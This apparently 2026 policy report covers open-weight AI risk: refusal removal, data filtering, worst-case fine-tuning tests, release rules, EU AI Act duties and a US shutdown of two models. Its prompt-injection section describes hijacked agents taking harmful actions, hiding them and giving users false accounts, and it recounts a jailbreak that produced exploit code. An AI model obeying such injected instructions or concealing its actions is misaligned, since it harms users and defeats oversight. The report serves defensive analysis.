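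Most importantly, Maier's account of the test mentions no attempt to restore the skill by further training, which is the obvious next step for a capable attacker. Forkast reports that K3's refusals did not prevent it from attempting offensive tasks in the July assessment. K3.1 Pro may refuse more or less often, but once the weights are public, refusals matter less than whether the model lacks the skill.

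### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in place and adds a habit of declining to use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that compares such training to a thin wrapper around the model's abilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its own models, lists findings that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a single pattern in the numbers the model computes as it reads. Someone can therefore remove the habit by changing very little, and the model keeps its other abilities.

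Removing a model's safeguards also takes little effort, as the 2024 experiment with ten hostile examples showed. Most misusers don't need to do it themselves, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

A safety test of the original model reveals little about the modified versions people will use. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) note that nobody has to test a modified copy before uploading it, and that each generation of copies can differ more from the model the developer tested.

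To restore knowledge that a model lacks, an attacker has to find it, put it into a form the model can learn from, and train until the model can use it. Removing a refusal requires none of these steps. How much this helps defenders depends on how hard the material is to find and how much training the model needs.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford measured that advantage in biology. They trained several models from scratch on different selections of the same text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

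Their full filter had two stages:

1. Another model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the documents in which the program had found two or more of the terms. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell threat-related biology from ordinary text, and it discarded whatever scored above a threshold.

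The search needs little computing power and handled most of the filtering, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team compared a strict and a milder version. The strict version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The milder version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded only 5% of that phase's documents.

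The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon maker would need. Some of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

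The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text. The models resisted for all 10,000 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles also had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

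The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Hyperstack's price for older H100s. A determined attacker could easily pay for ten times as much training, though a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a safe stand-in for dangerous material. Someone assembling the dangerous material itself would need rare expertise, and would therefore need the model less.

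### When the answer is in the prompt

A serious weakness of filtering is that a model that has never read about a subject can still understand a passage on it. The team found this with a test of 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts without the summaries, but when the team put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as ordinary ones. Many models now search the web for such passages themselves.

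Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the dangerous passage with a search tool can also read it without a model, so the model's contribution may be small. This is reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact from a single paper, but less so when a novice needs help choosing among hundreds of papers and applying them. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They note that the same may be true of models, though nobody has directly tested this in large ones. If so, a filtered model would be worse at researching the filtered subjects, even with web access.

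The experiment was also limited because the models were small and well below the standard of their time, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can produce abuse without precise facts, whereas it learns a laboratory method from a small number of documents. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

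Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed this ranking. Tse and colleagues rate data filtering among the most durable defences available. They are less hopeful about unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training but tends to hide it instead. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought the knowledge back. However, no one has worked out in general which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer filtering a new subject has to guess what to remove.

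*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to produce a model that stays useful but cannot learn a chosen ability from new data after release. Filtering alone cannot prevent such learning, because an attacker can still train the model on a subject it lacks. Casper and colleagues report that no safeguard against attacks supplying the information through tools has yet survived tampering.

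### Testing the worst version of a model

If anyone can modify a published model, the developer needs to know how dangerous a modified version could be. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it used its best training methods to try to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

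The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed the same. They then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser, expert data and laboratory protocols. Another model had inserted errors into the protocols for it to find. They trained a second version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

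The decision rested on two comparisons, one of them with o3, an OpenAI model that anyone could already use through the company's service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it expects a model to give novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on all the others. The hacking version improved slightly on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and it still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

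OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training. After that training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the group, but only by a small margin. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little biological risk, and the results contributed to its decision to go ahead.

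This test was much more demanding than measuring how often the released model refuses. It was also conservative, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, so the test probably overstated how far gpt-oss exceeded them.

The hacking result has held up less well. OpenAI's extra training in 2025 produced almost no improvement. In 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot made large gains in exploit-writing through post-training alone, using bigger base models and far more tasks. Published weights stay available while training methods improve, so a worst-case test covers only the methods that exist when it is run. A much smaller model like gpt-oss probably can't be trained to hack as well, but the 2025 test did not settle how capable it could become.

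OpenAI's report also gives reason to doubt partial filtering. The company roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Wallace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that an attacker would not gain quickly by adding the missing text back. It could also mean that the reduction achieved little. Deep Ignorance removed nearly all the relevant documents it could find, which may be why it worked.

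Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models in 2026, and four outside organisations examined the released versions. The company trained variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. OpenAI had also trained for the dangerous skills themselves in its test.

### Why hacking is harder to cut out than pathogen knowledge

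Much of what a bioweapon maker needs to know is specific experimental findings, such as which reagent works and under what conditions. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns these from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning, so a developer may be able to filter them out without harming ordinary use. The company treats this as a hypothesis. A capable enough model might derive some of what the filter removed.

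Hacking skills are much harder to separate from ordinary programming skills. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to work out which input makes the program fail, and producing that input is also the first stage of an exploit. A model that learns how memory is laid out, how operating systems separate programs and how to debug a crash has learned most of what it needs to repair flaws and to exploit them. A filter can remove articles about exploits, but it cannot remove this general knowledge without ruining the model's ability to program.

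OpenAI's failed attempt to improve gpt-oss supports this. Wallace and colleagues found that the model lost hacking challenges mostly because of general faults, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Any developer who fixes those faults to sell a better coding agent also makes the model better at hacking, even without adding any documents about security. Moonshot's result fits this explanation, since most of K3.1 Pro's improvement in exploit-writing remained after the security data was removed.

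However, Moonshot's result may understate how much filtering can reduce hacking skill. K3.1 Pro started from the weights of K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training. Deep Ignorance filtered data from the start of training. A coding model filtered that early might lose more hacking skill, though it would probably also be less useful to defenders.

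The missing skill, writing exploits, is also easier to restore than laboratory technique would be. An exploit either works or fails, so a computer can grade thousands of practice attempts overnight. Z.ai had AI agents build many of its training tasks. Teaching a model laboratory technique requires experts to write and check the material, and sometimes an actual experiment. An attacker with enough chips could therefore probably retrain K3.1 Pro using publicly known software flaws and automatic grading. Few criminals have those chips, so removing the skill may still hinder ordinary misusers who don't retrain the model.

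Removing dangerous skills also makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. But a maintainer who downloads K3.1 Pro for that purpose gets the same reduced ability as an attacker, because the skills are missing from the weights they both download.

### The rule that allows publication

Moonshot, OpenAI and Thinking Machines all justified their releases partly by comparing them with models people could already use. The usual rule is that a developer may publish a model if it does not extend what open-weight models can already do. Tse and colleagues call the difference a new model makes "marginal risk" and would match precautions to it. A model more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive tests and outside audits, a model that matches them would need standard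 tests, and a model well below them would need only light checks.

The argument for the rule is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. It also deprives people of benefits such as private use on their own machines, cheaper products, and research that needs access to the weights. Thinking Machines notes that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

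The rule can permit a large total increase in dangerous capability when many developers apply it one after another. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and tests can't reliably distinguish models 4 points apart. A developer whose model solves 44% can honestly report no clear advance and publish it. The next developer compares its model with that one and publishes at 48%. After ten such releases, anyone can download a model that solves 80% of the tasks, and no developer has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues, who found gpt-oss marginally above the open-weight models of its day, warn about this sequence in their report. Tse and colleagues also accept that small increases can add up, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

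More precise tests would not solve the problem, because one careless developer can also raise the baseline. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The rule then allows every other developer to publish models up to that level. In Moonshot's test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash and failed the rule. If DeepSeek had published a model that scored 91%, Moonshot could have released the unfiltered version and still passed.

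Moonshot's own wording is more permissive, because an "absolute" frontier includes closed models. Moonshot's defence is that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Open-weight models usually trail by longer than that in hacking, so such a rule would seldom stop a release. The permitted level of capability would also rise with every new model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the rule could at most delay a dangerous ability.

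A rule about added risk also has trouble assigning responsibility when several releases together cause many deaths. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives one author's rough guess that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than publishing none. If five such models came out, the rule would assign nearly all those deaths to the first and almost none to the other four. To prevent the deaths, the rule would have to stop the first release, which is hard to identify if models approach that capability gradually.

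The same post gives a reason not to stop too early. Its author worries most about AI systems taking control from humans, and thinks open-weight models may reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Moonshot's own defence is that abilities should spread gradually. Ten steps of 4 points give maintainers some warning at each step, unlike one jump of 40 points. The rule forbids that jump, and a developer can apply it without knowing exactly how much capability is too much.

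This defence is sound only if defenders use the time between steps. Tse and colleagues propose a test that takes account of this by comparing society's capacity to absorb harm with what a modified model could do, who could get it and where they could use it. Whether a given model is acceptable could then change from year to year, depending on how well hospitals, software maintainers and DNA suppliers had prepared. Z.ai, which helped write the proposal, makes its money from open-weight models, yet the proposal sets a lower danger threshold for them than for closed ones. It also calls for suspending a release when a model crosses a fixed red line, whatever others have published.

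Thinking Machines considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It also asks whether a new model makes an existing ability easier to use, for example by being smaller or simpler to customise. It prefers to widen access in stages, starting with a monitored service, then offering hosted fine-tuning, and finally publishing the weights if the evidence allows. Toh and Jain argue that developers should never publish the weights of the most capable models and that regulators should decide who may use those models.

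Developers could correct part of the drift themselves by comparing each new model with the best open-weight model of a year earlier as well as with the latest one. In the example above, with five releases a year, this comparison would show a 20-point rise where each developer had reported no clear change. Acting on that result is harder, because a fixed limit works only if every developer near it stops there. Once DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash, anyone able to run it had access to that level of skill, however much Moonshot restricted its own models.

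## A company that builds on a downloaded model, and its duties under the EU AI Act

Anyone who builds a product on a model's published weights has to supply many of the safeguards. Suppose a German online retailer of household appliances, with 60 employees, downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of old customer correspondence, and runs it on rented servers as a customer-service agent. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Outsiders may misuse the agent even though the retailer has no wish to, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email that it will read.

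The retailer cannot stop criminals who run the same weights themselves. But like anyone who maintains a system that attackers target, it can help protect its own systems and customers from attacks, whichever model the attacker uses.

### What the retailer has to supply

| Safeguard | What the retailer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Screens incoming messages and the agent's replies | Attackers change their wording |
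| Limits on actions | Caps automatic refunds at €50 | Delays some legitimate refunds |
| Isolation | Lets the agent open only the account of the customer who has logged in | That one account is still exposed |
| Logging | Records every message and every action | Someone may read the log too late |
| Human approval | Has an employee confirm larger refunds | The employee may approve without checking |
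| Updates | Looks out for corrected weights, then tunes and tests again | The work recurs with every new version |

Using a downloaded model gives the retailer more work than using a closed one, because a closed model's developer would provide some filtering and monitoring and would correct the model centrally. But much of the retailer's work is the same with either model, including limiting refunds, isolating accounts and deciding when an employee must approve something.

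Trained refusals are a poor substitute for these controls, as Fasano and colleagues showed with GLM-5.3. Fine-tuning may weaken the refusals further, so the retailer needs to test its tuned copy.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An agent receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it looks up as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. In an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, an attacker puts a command in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a delivery note.

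*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. The scenarios included shopping, healthcare, finance and programming. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contained an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

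The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Agents that call other software, as the retailer's agent does, were more vulnerable on average than agents that write code or operate a screen.

These rates understate the risk to a company whose agent can move money, because they leave out most attacks that worked but left a trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in about a quarter of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken it in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

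However, participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off. But an attacker who knows which open-weight model a shop uses can practise on a private copy, where no host will notice the failed attempts.

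Using an obscure model also gives little protection. When the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all the models, 53% worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### American and Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. In other tests, CAISI often got agents to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

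The American government has an interest in this comparison. NIST's announcement quotes the commerce secretary, who called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The competition provides some independent evidence of DeepSeek's weakness, since participants hijacked its V3.1 model at least once in every scenario it faced. But the model with the highest overall hijacking rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was American and closed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found that the developer's training method mattered more than general ability.

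A newer Chinese model did much better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result is weaker evidence because the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

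CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the American models with the safeguards their customers get. The comparison therefore shows the retailer what each option offers before the retailer adds anything. It also shows that country of origin is a poor guide, so the retailer should compare individual models.

### Limiting the damage

Better filters and more robust models reduce successful attacks but don't eliminate them. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences whose reported failure rate was 0%. They recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

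A simple calculation shows why the retailer should start with those restrictions:

expected loss = hostile messages × success rate × largest loss per success.

Suppose the agent receives 20 hostile messages a week and can refund up to €2,000 at a time. At Kimi K2's attack success rate of 4.8%, the retailer would lose up to €1,920 a week on average. Switching to a model with a 0.5% rate would reduce that to €200. Keeping Kimi K2 but capping automatic refunds at €50 would reduce it to €48. These figures assume one refund per successful attack, so the retailer would also need to limit refunds per account.

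Isolation works similarly. Even if a hidden instruction persuades the agent to try to send out every customer's address, the account software rejects the request because the agent has permission to open only one account.

Logs and human approval are less dependable. Egan and Withers observe in *Agent Security RFI* that agents used to finish tasks quickly with a person meaningfully involved, but now often work alone for long periods. Dziemian and colleagues consider the full record of an agent's actions too long for people to inspect effectively, though software can help by flagging unusual sequences, such as a new delivery address followed by a large refund. A hijacked agent may also give a false account of what it did, so an employee who approves a refund should see the order itself as well as the agent's summary of it.

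### What a model card leaves out

Before choosing a model, the retailer would probably read its model card, the description that a developer publishes with the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What came with the model | Share of the 500 models |
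|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure overstates how much a deployer learns. Many safety sections contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. They don't describe how the developer tested the model, how it failed or what kind of attack made it fail. The retailer could not tell from such a card whether a hidden instruction in an email is a serious risk.

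Developers also rarely disclose in model cards which other models influenced the training. A model trained on another model's answers may have picked up that model's tendencies and weaknesses. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how often a model is downloaded and the depth of its safety documentation.

One proposal is a standard safety card covering a model's origins, safety training and test results. Deployers would find the test results most useful, provided the developer reported failures as well as successes.

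### What the AI Act requires of the developer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some of this documentation. It has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is normally the company that develops such a model and first makes it available in the EU, and the website that stores the files does not count as the provider.

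The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty of the model's provider | Most models | Exempt open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
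| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. It must also publish the weights, the model's structure and information about its use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to get separate permission. The Commission does, however, allow an exempt developer to place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Chae and colleagues warn that a separate use policy may have no legal force if the developer also applies a standard open-source licence, because such licences grant broad rights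 without conditions.

The exemption removes the duty that would help the retailer most, the developer's duty to give companies building on its model the documentation they need. The developer still has to publish the model's capabilities, limitations and instructions for use, but a vague warning might satisfy that condition. The exemption does not cover models above the systemic-risk threshold, so a retailer building on one of those is entitled to full documentation. If the developer does not supply it, the retailer can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

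The threshold of 10²⁵ operations can miss capable models such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can designate such a model based on its capabilities or impact. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but the Commission does not accept added safeguards as a reason to remove it from the class.

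A developer may also have first offered its model outside the EU and clearly excluded the EU. Under the guidelines, the company that builds the model into a European product then counts as the model's provider. The retailer would have to document a model it did not train and, if the model has systemic risk, carry out the risk tests too. A 60-person company could hardly do that, so it should check for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

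### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning can also turn a company into a model provider. The guidelines draw the line at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it reads. If the retailer's model uses 40 billion parameters per token, fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens takes

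6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about one part in 280,000 of the amount that would make the retailer a provider. It would have to train on roughly 14 trillion tokens to reach the line.

If the company doing the fine-tuning doesn't know how much computing power the original training took and cannot estimate it, a fixed line applies instead:

| Original model | Line if the training compute is known | Line if it is unknown |
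|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Just over 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In the first row, the threshold is 60 times lower if the developer does not disclose the model's training compute. This does not affect the retailer, whose fine-tuning uses far less compute than any figure in the table, but it could affect a company that specialises in adapting models.

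According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a downloaded model enough to take on duties under the Act has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties of risk testing and incident reporting.

### What computing power does not measure

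The Commission chose computing power as the measure because companies can estimate it before training, without agreeing on a test of capability. It calls computing power an imperfect stand-in for capability and acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold.

Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safety training for 20 cents, fall far below the line. More ambitious changes also fall below it. At $2 per chip-hour, and assuming that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the line of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $4.6 million. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least $1 million of computing power, a minimum that is less than a quarter of the cost of reaching the line.

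Large capability gains can also come from post-training alone, as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. When the original developer does this work, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and a developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it. If another company had achieved the same capability gains by training the published weights of GLM-5.2, it would normally have become a provider only if the extra training took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

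The rules for counting computing power widen this gap. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers must count the computing power used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly available, but not the computing power used to train the stronger model. The company can therefore make its model much more capable while counting little computing power.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute is only an indication of such a change. The Commission could therefore argue that a modification that used little compute but greatly improved hacking skill meets the test. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Meanwhile,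 a small company deciding whether it is a provider will look at the one-third threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the 20-cent attack would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including the retailer, and criminals would ignore it. A rule based on the kind of change made to the model would be more precise. For instance, the EU could place duties on anyone who republishes a model with systemic risk after removing its refusals, however little the removal cost. Such a rule would still be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders, though the websites that store their files could help.

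### What the Act requires of the retailer

The retailer is probably the provider of an AI system, because it built the agent and put it into service, but it is not a model provider. It is also the deployer, because it uses the agent in its own business. For ordinary customer service, these roles bring few duties under the AI Act. The retailer must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated text in a form that software can read. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the marking duty has covered new systems since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December.

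Neither duty would stop a hijacked agent from paying out refunds. The pressure to isolate accounts comes mainly from EU data protection law, which requires appropriate security for personal data, and from the retailer's wish not to lose money.

The retailer would have more duties if it gave the agent a more sensitive task, such as assessing which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with employment, education and law enforcement. As provider, the retailer would have to manage risks systematically and make the system accurate and secure. As deployer, it would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties match several safeguards the retailer should have anyway.

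They do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Cobalt, another law firm, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of generated content, for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
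| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Agents that assess credit can therefore operate for another year before the Act's main protections apply to them. If recent progress continues, open-weight models will improve considerably in that time.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order changes or a recall, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall could remove an open-weight model from official download pages, but not from the servers of companies that already have it. National authorities supervise most companies in the retailer's position. The AI Office supervises companies that provide both the model and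 the system, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has expanded the Office's role.

### When a customer is harmed

The AI Act lets authorities punish a company, but a customer who suffers harm has to claim compensation under a different law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

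The directive also makes a company liable for a product it substantially modifies outside the original maker's control, as if it had made the product itself. Gomes accordingly lists product liability as the main legal check on deployers of modified models. A change can count as substantial because it creates a new danger or increases an existing one, regardless of how much computing power it took. The directive can therefore cover modifications that use too little computing power to fall under the one-third rule.

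The directive, though, covers only some of the harms the retailer's agent is likely to cause. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not for purely financial losses such as a refund paid to a thief. Customers would have to recover those under contract or data protection law. A customer would have a stronger case if the agent told them to bypass a heater's safety switch and they were burnt. Even then, a court would first have to decide whether an agent that a shop runs for its own customers is a product or part of a service.

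The directive gives the retailer a reason to keep good logs, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The retailer also cannot count on the model's developer to share the damages. Free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, and a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product. A developer that publishes weights as part of its business may not qualify for the exemption, but an injured customer will probably find it easier to sue a shop in Germany than a developer in Beijing.

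### Can a small company carry these duties?

A 60-person retailer has no security researchers, and the developer may have told it very little about the model. If the law required expert testing from every deployer, many small companies would switch from open-weight models to rented closed ones. They would get better monitoring but depend on a few suppliers. The EU partly accepts this objection. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened", and Cobalt reports that the Omnibus extended reliefs for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

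However, only the retailer can do some of the work. It knows, as the developer does not, that this agent can issue refunds, that few refunds exceed €50 and that an address change just before a refund is suspicious. It can use ordinary software to cap refunds or restrict access to accounts. In the example above, the cap did more good than a model that was almost ten times harder to hijack. Small companies can reasonably carry duties of this kind.

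One competent tester can, however, test the underlying model for thousands of deployers. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, complains that by June the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants assessments within 72 hours of a model's release and calls for standard security tests at cloud companies that offer such models. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each model's weights were released. A retailer can usually wait that long before changing models, so the small number of assessments is a bigger problem for it than the delay.

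A public assessment covers the original model, but the retailer still has to check its own tuned copy. Some of the tools for this are free. Dziemian and colleagues have published their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight Qwen model, and CAISI has released its additions to another set of hijacking tests. An engineer could run these against the agent before launch and after every update.

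## Export controls and customer checks at cloud companies

The retailer's controls protect only its own business and customers. Governments can act earlier by limiting who may receive a model or by requiring cloud companies to check who rents chips to run one. In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two closed models, and their developer switched both off worldwide in response.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

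Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

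The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this particular skill from people who would misuse it.

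The government had a larger reason to worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so a method that defeated all of the safeguards would give ordinary customers Mythos 5's hacking capabilities. Anthropic reports that nobody had found such a method, and that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Switching off a hosted model while experts check a suspected weakness is a reasonable precaution, and it is impossible once a model's weights have been published. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted.

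| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic switches both models off |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
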